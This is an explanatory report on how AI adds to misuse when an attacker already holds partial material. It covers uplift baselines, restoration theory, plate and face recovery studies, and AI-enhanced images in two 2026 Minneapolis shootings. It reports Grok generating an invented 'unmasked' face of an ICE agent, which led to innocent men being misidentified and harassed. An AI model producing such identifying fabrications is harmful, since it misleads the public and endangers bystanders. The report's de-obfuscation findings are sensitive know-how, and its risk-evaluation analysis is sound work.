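# How AI adds to misuse by restoring, completing or correcting material an attacker already holds

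## How does improving what an attacker already has differ from making it from scratch?

Suppose Ana and Ben want the same harmful result from an AI model. Ana needs generation from scratch, in which the model works from her request alone. Ben already has an incomplete version of what he wants, such as a blurred photo, a poor recording, a document with passages blacked out, a laboratory protocol that fails, or a description of a software flaw. He needs the model to make this held material usable. Held material means any image, recording, document, protocol or code that a person has before asking a model for help. Most tests of AI misuse cover Ana's situation, and their results may not apply to Ben's.

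The usual name for what a model adds is uplift: the rise in a person's chance of success, or the fall in time and cost, compared with the best help available without the model. That comparison needs a baseline, which is what the same person could do with the same held material but without the model. Write T for everything else within reach (web search, ordinary software, a friend who knows the subject), M for the model and H for the held material. P(success | T) is then the probability of success given T alone, and the two uplifts are:

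Ana: U = P(success | T, M) − P(success | T)

Ben: U = P(success | H, T, M) − P(success | H, T)

Both terms in Ben's line include H, the material he already has. An evaluator who compares Ben with a model to Ana, who has neither the model nor the material, will wrongly attribute the material's effect to the model.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a guide to experiments that assign people at random to work with or without AI, lists conflicting uses of the word "uplift". The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance as uplift, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used the word for changes between model versions. The guide avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes improvement. That objection has some force here, since a model can fill a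 gap in Ben's material with something false and leave him worse off than before, making U negative.

### Four kinds of help

Restoration means estimating what a damaged or obscured original looked, sounded or read like, such as a face in a scratched family photo. Completion fills in missing parts, such as the words on the torn-off corner of a letter. Correction finds and fixes errors so that the thing works, such as the wrong amount of yeast in a bread recipe that keeps producing flat loaves. Conversion changes the form without adding content, such as by translating the letter into English or summarising it.

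Success means something different in each of these cases. The face in the photo has a true original, so one can at least in principle measure fidelity, which is how closely the output matches that original rather than how convincing it looks. The model fills gaps from its prior, meaning what it has learned about typical faces, voices, texts or procedures. Great-grandmother's face may differ from a typical one, which limits what anyone can recover. The recipe has no original to match, so the test is whether the loaf rises. Real requests also mix the kinds, since someone with a torn letter in Polish probably wants both completion and conversion.

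People commonly use models to improve material they already have. According to *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University summary of a large usage study, two-thirds of writing tasks involve editing, critiquing or translating text that the user supplied. The figure covers the general public and doesn't show how attackers use models. Still, a test that always begins with an empty page omits much of how people use these systems.

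The material an attacker holds also contains details that general knowledge can't replace. A model may know a lot about letters, but it can't reproduce one private letter unless someone supplies part of it. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022) measured a harmless case of this in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*. They built Ithaca, a neural network for damaged ancient Greek inscriptions, and tested it on what they call restoration and this report calls completion. They hid one to ten characters of intact text, so they knew the right answers. Two experts, who could search a large collection of inscriptions for parallels, filled about 25% of the gaps correctly. Ithaca alone got 62% right. When the experts could choose from a ranked list of Ithaca's 20 best guesses, they reached 72%.

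That is an uplift of some 46 percentage points, and the baseline is fair because the experts had the inscription and a search tool in both conditions. There were only two evaluators, but a later study with 23 historians points the same way. Historians working with Aeneas, a successor model for Latin inscriptions, filled gaps better than either the historians or the model alone, according to a 2025 Nature Asia press summary. Neither experiment included a from-scratch condition, and it is hard to see what one would be, because without the surviving text there is nothing to complete.

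### A task with five steps

Suppose a task has five steps that must all succeed, each with an independent 0.3 chance of success. Ana, who starts from scratch, has a 0.3⁵ = 0.00243 chance, or 0.24%. If a model raises one step's chance from 0.3 to 0.6, her overall chance rises to 0.6 × 0.3⁴ = 0.00486, or 0.49%, so she will still almost certainly fail. Ben already holds finished, correct material for the other four steps, so the same help raises his chance from 30% to 60%.

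When a model raises the chance of success at one step from p to q, the uplift is (q − p) multiplied by the chance that every other step succeeds. That multiplier is 0.3⁴ = 0.0081 for Ana and 1 for Ben, so Ben gains about 123 times as much from the same help.

Ana's and Ben's chances both double, so a ratio hides the difference between their gains. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring harmful uplift, recommends that developers publish uplift ratios along with the scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Those scores are essential for telling the two cases apart. Ana's gain would also be hard to detect in an experiment. By the standard sample-size formula (5% significance, 80% power), detecting her rise from 0.24% to 0.49% takes nearly 10,000 people in each group, while detecting Ben's rise from 30% to 60% takes about 40. Scoring success at several points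 along a task, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends, eases this problem.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that each person gets a single attempt. If people can tell when a step has failed and retry it as often as they like, everyone eventually succeeds and the model only saves them time. The average number of tries at a step is 1 divided by its probability of success. Ana needs an average of 16.7 tries in total without the model and 15 with it, while Ben needs 3.3 and 1.7. The model saves each of them 1.7 tries, a tenth of Ana's work and half of Ben's. This reverses the single-attempt case, where the proportional gain was equal and the absolute gain differed.

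*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between capability uplift, which enables more people to launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and larger in scale. When an attacker can easily retry a task, AI help with it is more likely to count as throughput uplift.

The other assumption is that the model helps with only one step. The table drops it, keeping the single attempt.

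| Who, and what the model does | Without model | With model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, one step at 0.6 | 0.24% | 0.49% | 0.24 points | 2 |
| Ben, last step at 0.6 | 30% | 60% | 30 points | 2 |
| Ana, all five steps at 0.6 | 0.24% | 7.8% | 7.5 points | 32 |
| Ana, all five steps at 0.95 | 0.24% | 77% | 77 points | 318 |
| Ben, last step at 0.95 | 30% | 95% | 65 points | 3.2 |

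Once the model raises every step above roughly 0.9, Ana gains more than Ben because she had more to gain. Ben's advantage therefore depends on the model being good at some steps and poor at others. As models get better at completing long tasks, the material an attacker already holds should matter less to how much the models add, unless it contains something no model can supply, such as the contents of a particular document or the face of a particular person.

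### Reasons for doubt

Few people may hold material like Ben's, and if so, a large uplift for them adds little to the total. With the toy numbers, a gain of 30 points for each holder and 0.24 for everyone else, holders account for most of the extra successes only if they make up more than about one in 124 of the people trying. At one in a thousand, they account for about a tenth. In either case, their gain would barely show in an average over all users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* raises this as a general problem with averages, since an effect near zero overall can hide a large one in a subgroup.

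The real proportion must vary enormously with the material, since working notes for a dangerous laboratory procedure are presumably scarce, while photos of other people are on nearly every phone.

People who already hold the material are often more skilled, which raises their chance of succeeding without AI. A chemist with a nearly working protocol may be able to find the fault unaided. If the chance of completing the last step is already 0.8 and the model raises it to 0.9, the uplift is 10 percentage points instead of 30. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that uplift could depend on many characteristics of the user and that researchers do not yet fully understand how.

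The argument that AI adds little because the attacker is already skilled is a good one for protocols and code, since getting partway usually takes some expertise. It is weak for a stolen document or someone else's photo, because a person can have either without knowing how to restore or complete it. Expertise also doesn't always reduce what AI adds. The evaluators who worked with Ithaca were specialists, yet their accuracy nearly tripled because they could not restore enough of the missing text on their own.

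Ordinary software may do the same job. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people used Photoshop to make sexualised images of others without consent well before generative AI, and that security researchers and attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws in software. Any such tool belongs in T, because leaving it out exaggerates the uplift from AI.

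AI can still add to misuse when an older tool exists. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk of openly available models considerable for altered intimate images, partly because those models are much easier for non-experts to use than Photoshop. They judged the added risk from automatically finding software flaws low, but they were assessing the models of early 2024, which much stronger ones have since replaced.

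The material may be wrong. The five-step example gave Ben four finished steps that were certain to be correct. If each is instead correct with probability 0.9, his chance without the model falls to 0.3 × 0.9⁴, or about 20%, and the model's help on the last step raises it to 39%. With 0.7 in place of 0.9 the figures are 7% and 14%, and at 0.3 his chances are the same as Ana's. Ben may not know how reliable his steps are. A model that completes a flawed draft fluently, without checking the rest, can make the flaw harder to see. One that is good at correction makes flaws easier to see and raises the reliability of all the steps, so the kind of help matters as much as the quality of the material.

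The part that AI improves may never have been what held the attacker back. Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to select seven typical attack chains, then looked in each for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers face serious hurdles. For every stage, they consider the time, effort and knowledge it takes and how easily the attacker can repeat it at scale. Ben gains a lot when his gap is at a bottleneck and the model can fill it. If his material covers the easy stages but leaves a hard one that the model can't help with, he gains very little.

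An evaluator can get this wrong with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) note that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023, although ChatGPT had come out in November 2022. Another monitoring group recorded a sharp drop after a free provider of web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email is probably not what limits phishing. The figures are now old, and they allow for other explanations, such as slow adoption.

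Cormac Herley argues that some scammers make their messages obviously suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people answer. If Herley is right, a model that corrected the spelling in such a message would improve the text but harm the scam. Uplift concerns the scam's chance of success, which better text does not always increase.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The wider literature discusses these questions in terms of marginal risk, which is the difference in risk relative to some baseline, while absolute risk is the total. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that nuclear energy and transport already use the idea. One European transport principle, for example, holds that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. They add that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than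 absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context.

Later papers on AI usually cite Kapoor and colleagues on marginal risk. They studied open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) anyone can download. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which these models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. Their framework has six steps: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, gather evidence of marginal risk, judge how easily society can defend against the new risk, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They used it to score seven studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found the analysis incomplete in six.

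Uplift describes one person's chances of success, while marginal risk in this sense also includes how many people try, how much harm a success does and the obstacles they face.

The best argument against treating material an attacker already holds as a separate category also comes from the framework. In its first step, Kapoor and colleagues ask the analyst to state who the attackers are and what resources they have. A half-working protocol is a resource, like money or training. On this view, an analyst who completes that step honestly has already accounted for Ben and doesn't need a separate category for cases like his.

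That seems logically right, but the separate heading has a practical use. Evaluators who start a test from a bare request are assuming that the attacker has nothing, often without saying so, and people then quote the result as the model's uplift. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a method that could make this assumption explicit. Analysts break a scenario into a sequence of events, set a baseline without AI for the sequence, and then estimate how AI changes each part. Material the attacker already holds would change the starting probabilities of some events. The method's developers have applied it to nine models of cybersecurity risk.

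There is still disagreement about which baseline to use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which one they mean. Suppose Ben's chance of success is 30% with no AI, 60% with last year's models and 63% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 33 points on a pre-AI baseline and 3 on a post-AI baseline. Each release can therefore look harmless on a post-AI baseline even as the total uplift from AI keeps growing.

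Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about accumulation. Williams and colleagues also found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models, in some cases as grounds for loosening their own safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparison with standard tools such as web search but rejects comparison with every available model, because some lack adequate safeguards and can do significant harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much risk open models add relative to closed ones, the comparison that prompted Kapoor and colleagues' work.

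Choosing a baseline is harder when an attacker already holds material, because that material can also come from a model. Ana may use one system to draft the four steps it handles well, then take the draft to another for the fifth, which puts her in Ben's situation when she reaches the second system. In the five-step example, the second model adds 30 points from that stage, but the two models together add nearly 60 compared with using no AI at all. Williams and colleagues make the related point that two competitors' models with slightly different strengths can do more harm in combination than either can alone.

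## What does a restoration model recover, and what does it invent?

Suppose Ben has a blurred photo of a car and asks a model to sharpen the number plate. Part of the result depends on the photo, and the rest comes from the model's prior. Both parts look equally sharp, so Ben can't tell them apart by eye. However good the picture looks, it could lead him to the wrong owner if some of the plate's characters came from the prior.

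Engineers treat restoration as an inverse problem, in which one works backwards from an effect to its cause:

y = A(x) + n

Here x is the original that a perfect camera would have recorded, A is the damage (blur, a coarse sensor, a steep viewing angle), n is random noise, and y is the image Ben holds. Recovering x from y usually has no single answer, because A destroys detail and several originals would have produced the same y.

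Say the plate has six characters. Three are clear, and blur leaves two possible readings for each of the others: 8 or B, 5 or S, 0 or D. Then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plates fit the photo. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each one:

P(x | y) = P(y | x) × P(x) / P(y)

P(x) is the prior probability of a plate, before anyone looks at the photo. P(y | x) is the probability of this photo if that plate is the true one. P(y) is the same for every candidate and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the blur fits all eight plates equally well, P(y | x) is the same for each, so their relative probabilities depend only on the prior. If the prior is flat, each plate has a one in eight probability.

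A trained model rarely has a flat prior. If 8 appeared three times as often as B in that position in its training data, and the other two positions had the same 3-to-1 imbalance, the most likely plate would get a probability of (3/4)³, or about 42%. That figure is correct only if the plates on Ben's road resemble those in the training data. If they don't, the output looks just as sharp but is wrong more often.

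### What sharpening can't add

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what any restorer can do:

I(x; x̂) ≤ I(x; y)

The restored image is x̂, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The restorer has access to this particular x only through y, so its output can't contain more information about x than y did. Ben's eight equally likely plates leave three bits missing, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers, and sharpening can't supply them. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) calls what remains unknown about x once y is known the "inherent uncertainty" of the problem, and it limits what any method can recover.

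The inequality limits what the image contains, but restoration can still increase how much of it a person can read. A plate photographed from the side may keep every digit in a form too squashed to make out. Software that stretches the image back adds no information about the plate, but it can still give Ben a large uplift.

The inequality also assumes that there is no other source of information about this x. A second frame from the same video would violate that assumption, as would an entry in a vehicle registry or a model whose training data included this particular car.

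If the restorer gives Ben one sharp plate and he trusts it, he will pursue the wrong driver seven times in eight. A list of all eight candidate plates always contains the right one, and he can check each against the registry. Suppose half of all possible plates are in use, and one car in twenty is a red hatchback like the one in the photo. Each wrong plate then has a 1 in 40 chance of belonging to a red hatchback. The chance that none of the seven does is (39/40)⁷, or about 84%, so Ben is usually left with a single car. The missing information came from the registry and the look of the car, not from the restorer.

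A restored number plate that is too unreliable for a court can still help someone trace a driver, because they can check several candidates and discard the wrong ones. An evaluator who scores only the single best output will miss this use. The candidates must include the correct plate, though, so the search would fail if the restorer were confidently wrong about a character the searcher took to be clear.

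### Realism against accuracy

A restorer may produce one sharp plate even when the photo supports eight. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) helps explain why by proving that a restorer can't, in general, be as realistic as possible and as accurate as possible at once. Accuracy here means low distortion, where distortion is the average difference between restored images and their true originals. Realism means how closely the outputs, as a group, resemble real images. It doesn't depend on matching the original, so a program that ignored Ben's photo and returned random photos of real cars would score perfectly on realism.

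A single uncertain character shows the conflict. Suppose it is equally likely to be an 8 or a B, and the squared difference between pictures of the two is d². If a restorer averages the two pictures, it produces a smudge that is d/2 away from the truth in either case, so the squared error is always d²/4. If it instead picks one at random and draws it sharply, the squared error is zero half the time and d² the other half, for an average of d²/2. The sharp character looks real but has, on average, twice the squared error of the smudge.

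Blau and Michaeli show that perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest achievable mean squared error. A restorer that picks a possible original at random, using the probabilities from Bayes' rule, has exactly twice that error, and in some problems another perfectly realistic method has less. Some trade-off between realism and distortion remains for any measure of distortion, not only squared error.

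Always choosing the most likely reading doesn't avoid the problem. If 8 is three times as likely as B, a model following this rule always writes 8, and every B disappears from the output. Blau and Michaeli demonstrated this by adding noise to grids of handwritten digits in which about one cell in eleven was blank. Averaging the possible originals produced blurry digits, while choosing the most likely original produced more and more blank cells as the noise grew.

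They also compared 16 methods for enlarging images fourfold and found none in the corner of the chart where both realism and accuracy would be best. Those methods are now old, but the theory is still in use. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates the trade-off with an exact formula from 2021, for squared error and one standard measure of realism:

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

D* is the smallest possible error, P* is how far the outputs of that most accurate restorer depart from realism, and P is the departure we are willing to accept. In the example of the smudged character, D* is d²/4 and P* is d/2, so perfect realism (P = 0) gives an error of d²/2, as before. Going halfway, to P = d/4, adds only a quarter of the full penalty, so the error grows fastest in the last steps towards perfect realism.

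The theorem matters little when the held image leaves little doubt about the original, because the smallest possible error is then close to zero and doubling it adds almost nothing. A restorer that falls well short of the limit can also improve in both accuracy and realism. The conflict between the two becomes serious when the image is badly degraded and the restorer is already good, and Cohen and colleagues find that it gets worse as the data have more dimensions. They also prove that perfect realism at least doubles the inherent uncertainty.

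Someone like Ben cares more about reading the plate than about accurate pixels. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) added this goal to the theory in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, proving that distortion, departure from realism and the rate of wrong classifications can't all be minimized at once. A restoration model tuned for attractive pictures may therefore be a poor choice for reading characters.

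### Number plates at steep angles

In *Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing*, Adamenko, Ben Aharon and colleagues (2026) tested when a camera installed for another purpose, such as one at a cash machine, captures enough of a passing plate for software to read it. Their main test used artificial plates with random six-digit numbers. They tilted each plate sideways and vertically by up to 89 degrees, added mild blur, colour changes and compression, and straightened the result. A restoration model then cleaned the image, and a standard text reader tried to read it. They counted an angle as recoverable if the reader reached 90% accuracy there.

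The study compared five restorers. Three were discriminative, the study's term for models trained mainly to match the correct clean image as closely as possible. These were two versions of U-Net, a common image-processing network, and Restormer, a transformer. The other two were generative, meaning they were trained to produce images that look real. Pix2Pix is trained to produce images that a second network, which separates real images from fakes, will classify as real. Diffusion-SR3 starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the damaged image.

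The best single restorer could recover 90% of the grid of angles, and all the restorers together could recover 92%. Recovery broke down when both angles passed about 80 degrees. Sideways tilt reduced recovery more than vertical tilt for every restorer, because it squeezes neighbouring digits into each other. These results suggest that the geometry of the photo limits recovery more than the choice of model does.

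A wide outer boundary of success can still contain failures, so the study reports two numbers. Coverage is the share of the grid inside that boundary. The reliability score F measures the failures inside it, giving more weight to those farther from the boundary. F is calculated by squaring each failure's distance from the boundary, adding up the squares, dividing by the enclosed area and taking the square root. A lower score is better, and zero means there are no failures inside. Adamenko and colleagues trained each restorer twice, the second time with more examples at extreme angles.

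| Restorer | Type | Coverage, standard training | F, standard | Coverage, extreme training | F, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Discriminative | 0.920 | 0.102 | 0.920 | 0.146 |
| U-Net Conditional | Discriminative | 0.922 | 0.144 | 0.923 | 0.115 |
| Restormer | Discriminative | 0.926 | 0.094 | 0.927 | 0.207 |
| Pix2Pix | Generative | 0.915 | 0.168 | 0.905 | 0.163 |
| Diffusion-SR3 | Generative | 0.894 | 0.569 | 0.892 | 1.122 |

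Diffusion-SR3 covers nearly as much of the grid as the others but is far less reliable within it. In one example it turned the first digit of 132086 into a clean 9, while Restormer left a blur. This difference follows from the trade-off between closeness to the correct image and plausibility. Training for closeness pushes an uncertain digit towards the average of its possible readings, which looks smudged, while training for plausibility pushes it towards one definite digit, right or wrong. The smudge is more useful because a person or a confidence check can reject it.

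On artificial plates, only Diffusion-SR3's result suggests that generative restorers are unreliable. Pix2Pix is also generative, and its F is close to those of the discriminative models, so these figures don't quite show that the class as a whole is unreliable.

The researchers also used photos of real Chinese and Brazilian plates. None showed a plate at 60 degrees or more, so they tilted the images digitally. The same recogniser read each plate before and after restoration, so the baseline is fair. At angles above 45 degrees, the best restorer raised the share of Chinese plates read entirely correctly from 42.5% to 80.8%. The share rose from 63.2% to 86.1% for the older Brazilian design and from 66.0% to 96.5% for the newer one. These large gains don't conflict with the data-processing inequality, because the restorer made information already in the image easier for the recogniser to use.

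Diffusion-SR3 produced measured negative uplift on the older Brazilian plates, where correct readings fell from 63.2% to 53.6%. On the Chinese plates it barely changed coverage, but Pix2Pix cut coverage from 0.445 to 0.050 by writing clean, wrong characters even on plates that were readable before. Coverage is a strict measure because an angle counts only if at least 90% of readings succeed, and Pix2Pix still got 56% of the extreme-angle plates right. Discriminative training had an advantage in this study, but not a uniform one, since the discriminative model U-Net Conditional also failed to widen coverage on the Chinese plates.

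All the restorers were trained on the kind of distortion they were tested on, and the plates had a known format. A blurred snapshot from an unknown camera would be harder to restore. However, whole-plate accuracy understates what a searcher might get. Adamenko and colleagues cite earlier work on degraded Brazilian plates in which restoration raised recognition from 12.7% to 74.2%, counting a plate as recognised if at least five of its seven characters were right. Five correct characters would not prove which car it was, but they might be enough for a searcher with access to a registry.

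### Blur that someone added on purpose

People also use blur to withhold an image. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Prompts*, built an image generator that gives trial users a blurred preview and paying users the clear version. They tested whether a trial user could recover the clear version with any of four existing restoration tools, and none brought back the fine detail. Output from Real-ESRGAN and Restormer scored slightly worse than the untouched preview on both measures of accuracy.

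DiffBIR, the best of the four general-purpose tools tested, raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of pixel accuracy, by 4.39% and a measure of structural similarity by 1.76%. PSNR is logarithmic, so the 4.39% figure understates the gain. The rise from 21.5 to 22.5 decibels corresponds to about a fifth less squared error. The restored images were still visibly blurred. The test is good evidence about these four tools but weaker evidence about how much any tool could recover, because it did not establish how much information the previews still contained.

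Heavier obscuring leaves a restoration model less information to work with. In *DiTTo*, Choi and Oh (2026) present a system that chooses and applies restoration tools in sequence. They note that strong blur or mosaic over faces and number plates removes most of the signal, so anything a model produces from it is closer to invention than to recovery, and they warn against treating the result as identifying evidence. This is their judgement rather than an experimental result, but it agrees with the theory.

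Some deliberate changes to an image are too faint to see, such as watermarks that identify its source or alterations meant to stop others from training models on it. A restoration model can treat these marks as damage because they are small departures from a clean image. In *Efficient Image Restoration with State-Dependent Forward Diffusion*, Luo, Gustafsson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that people could misuse high-quality restoration models to remove such protection, but they did not test how often this would work.

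### Enhanced images as evidence

In January 2026, federal immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) reports conflicting accounts of the moments before the shooting. The homeland security secretary reportedly said that Pretti was "brandishing" a gun, while local authorities said that agents shot him after taking his legally registered gun away. People then shared a sharp picture of the scene thousands of times online. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the news agency AFP that it was an AI-enhanced version of a real video frame.

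The AI-altered picture of immigration officers' scuffle with Alex Pretti was made from a very poor video frame. The model therefore had some record of the scene to work from, whereas in the AI "unmasking" of a federal agent, a mask had covered the part of the face that the model supplied. The general shapes in the picture matched the video, but many details did not. A kneeling agent had no head or hands, and a man's boot had become something like a lump of rock or ice. Thompson's fact check for Lead Stories, *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, compared the picture with the original frame and found that the model had also added a wedding band to one agent's hand.

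Some viewers thought the enhanced picture showed a gun in Pretti's hand. The original videos, which Lead Stories reviewed frame by frame, show that another agent had already disarmed him by then. The picture therefore misled people about the fact in dispute, whether or not its maker meant to deceive anyone.

A missing head is easy to notice, but nobody could have identified the wedding band as an error from the enhanced picture alone. Better models will presumably make fewer obvious errors, but they still can't recover what the camera failed to record, so their remaining errors will be harder to notice. Automatic checks face a separate problem, which *HalluGen* (2025) describes as circular. To study invented details in restored images, researchers need examples with those details labelled, but experts often disagree on the labels.

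The Pretti picture also shows that a restored image can do harm without being accurate. Ben needs the true plate, or at least a list that contains it, because a false one sends him to the wrong car. Someone who wants to persuade the public needs only a picture that people believe, and generative restorers are good at making images look real.

In *State of Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in King County, the defence wanted to show the jury a phone video that it had enhanced with AI software. The judge excluded the enhanced version, finding that forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method. Luo and colleagues likewise warn against treating restored images as ground truth in forensics, surveillance, identity verification or legal evidence. A trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and this one depended on whether experts accepted the technique, so a court might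 admit video enhanced with a tool that analysts had tested and accepted.

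## What happens when a model fills in a hidden face or body?

A photo of a masked person contains no record of the mouth and jaw, whereas a blurred video frame retains some information about what it shows. Clothing similarly hides most of a body. A model that removes a mask or clothing must generate the missing part from patterns it learned in training, so this is completion rather than restoration. Who gets hurt depends largely on whether the real or the invented part of the finished picture identifies someone.

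### The "unmasked" agent

On January 7, 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Nicole Good, 37, in her vehicle in Minneapolis. He wore a mask in the eyewitness videos, but within hours a picture of him without it was spreading online. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), the picture appeared to come from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after users of the social network X asked it to "unmask" him.

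Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, traced the AI images of the unmasked agent to frames of one bystander's video. Duke (2026), in *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting*, reports that one user's caption credited Grok. Other posts presented the image as a real photograph and asked people to name the man. Duke found no footage of the agent without a mask, so viewers had nothing to check the face against.

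The name Steve Grove began to circulate with the picture that night. NPR could not establish where the name came from. By the next morning people were turning their anger on two men who had nothing to do with the shooting. One was Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and woke to find his Facebook page under attack. He told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal. The other was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, which said it was monitoring what it believed to be a coordinated disinformation campaign.

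Hany Farid, the Berkeley specialist who also examined the Pretti picture, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to hallucinate facial details. The result may be clear, he wrote, but "devoid of reality with respect to biometric identification". Grok drew one of many different mouths and jaws that would have fitted the visible part of the agent's face.

A face filled in by a model can look convincing and still be the wrong person's. *LAFR* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in training face restorers. A restored face that has drifted into someone else's scores almost as well on the usual measures of image error as one that hasn't. The method adds a separate penalty for identity errors, which requires comparing the restored face with the true one during training. People who saw the Grok picture had no true face to compare it with.

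Tuquero notes that the Missouri gun-shop owner resembled the man in the picture. Even without his denial, the resemblance is weak evidence that he was the agent, because a plausible invented face will resemble many people. If a stranger would accept only one man in 100,000 as a match, about 1,300 of the roughly 130 million adult men in the United States would qualify, and the real agent might not be among them.

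Several news outlets soon identified a different man as the agent. Officials had said that a car dragged the agent in June 2025, and the details matched a court filing that named an officer. The missing information came from outside records, just as it came from the vehicle registry for Ben's number plate. Grok's uplift was negative for anyone who wanted the right name, since they had no suspect before they used it and a false one afterwards.

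### Choosing from a list and drawing a face

Software can sometimes identify a hidden face if the searcher has a list of people it might belong to, because a little surviving information may be enough to choose among them. Choosing one person out of 530 takes about nine bits of information, because 2⁹ is 512, while choosing one out of 8 billion takes 33. A picture with nine bits of information about identity could therefore single out one of 530 celebrities but would leave about 15 million candidates worldwide. Drawing the face accurately takes more information than picking it from the list, because the drawing must also show the correct features that aren't needed to tell the listed people apart.

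*Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) trained neural networks to recognise people from photos in which a mosaic or blur hid the face. The networks picked from a set of known people and did not draw the hidden face. With 530 celebrities and a mosaic of squares 16 pixels wide, the network identified the right person 57% of the time, against 0.19% for random guessing, and the right person was among its top five guesses 72% of the time. With 40 people and YouTube's face-blurring tool, it was also right 57% of the time, against 2.5% for random guessing.

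These attacks needed clear photos of everyone who might appear, as well as access to the method that hid the faces. McPherson and colleagues point out that the operator of a social network could have the photos. The users who asked Grok about the ICE agent had no such set of photos to start with. The recognition models are ten years old, so the 57% figure doesn't show the limit of what software can do now.

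A system that always picks the closest match from a list will name someone even when the person in the photo isn't on it. Suppose only one obscured photo in ten shows a listed person. If the system is right about 57% of those, fewer than 6% of all the names it gives will be correct, and the rest will belong to people who aren't in the photo.

In *Privacy Blur* (2025), Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Meta tested drawing and choosing separately. They used digits and number plates because recognising real people from hidden faces raised ethical concerns. In the drawing test, software tried to reverse the obscuring, and an ordinary digit reader then read the result. In the choosing test, a classifier trained on labelled examples, obscured in the same way, picked one of the ten digits. The table gives the share of handwritten digits each approach got right.

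| Method of obscuring | Drawing, then reading | Choosing from ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter blur | 79.8% | 97.6% |
| Heavier blur | 58.8% | 95.8% |
| Mosaic of 16 squares | 23.4% | 83.5% |
| Mosaic of 4 squares | 14.7% | 51.2% |
| One flat colour | 5.6% | 22.1% |

Reducing a digit to a mosaic of 16 squares almost prevents a model from redrawing it, but a classifier choosing among the possible digits is still right 84% of the time. Even with a single flat patch, the classifier does about twice as well as chance, presumably because some digits use more ink than others. Photos of house numbers are messier, and the classifier's accuracy on them fell to 55% with 16 squares and 24% with four, which is close to guessing. Mahloujifar and colleagues expect faces to be easier to hide than digits, because there are many similar faces but only a few distinct digits.

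Blur was also easier to reverse than a coarse mosaic, because blur spreads the information in each pixel over its neighbours, while the mosaic throws most of it away. On number plates, reversing the lighter blur raised the share of characters read correctly from 35% to 88%, and reversing the heavier blur raised it from 26% to 60%. With a mosaic of 16 squares, the share stayed at 24.6%.

This result is compatible with the experiment by Shi and colleagues, in which four restoration tools failed to bring back the detail in blurred previews. Those tools were general-purpose, but the attacker in the Meta test knew the exact blurring software and its settings. Mahloujifar and colleagues deliberately chose that worst case, and many real attackers would know less.

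### Restoring a face before searching for it

If Ben has a poor security-camera image and a list of possible people, he might restore the face before running the search. Evidence from real cameras suggests that this helps only a little. Das, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*, tested it with 1,581 camera images of 130 people, matching each image to the nearest face in a set of clear reference photos. Without restoration, 62.6% of the matches were correct.

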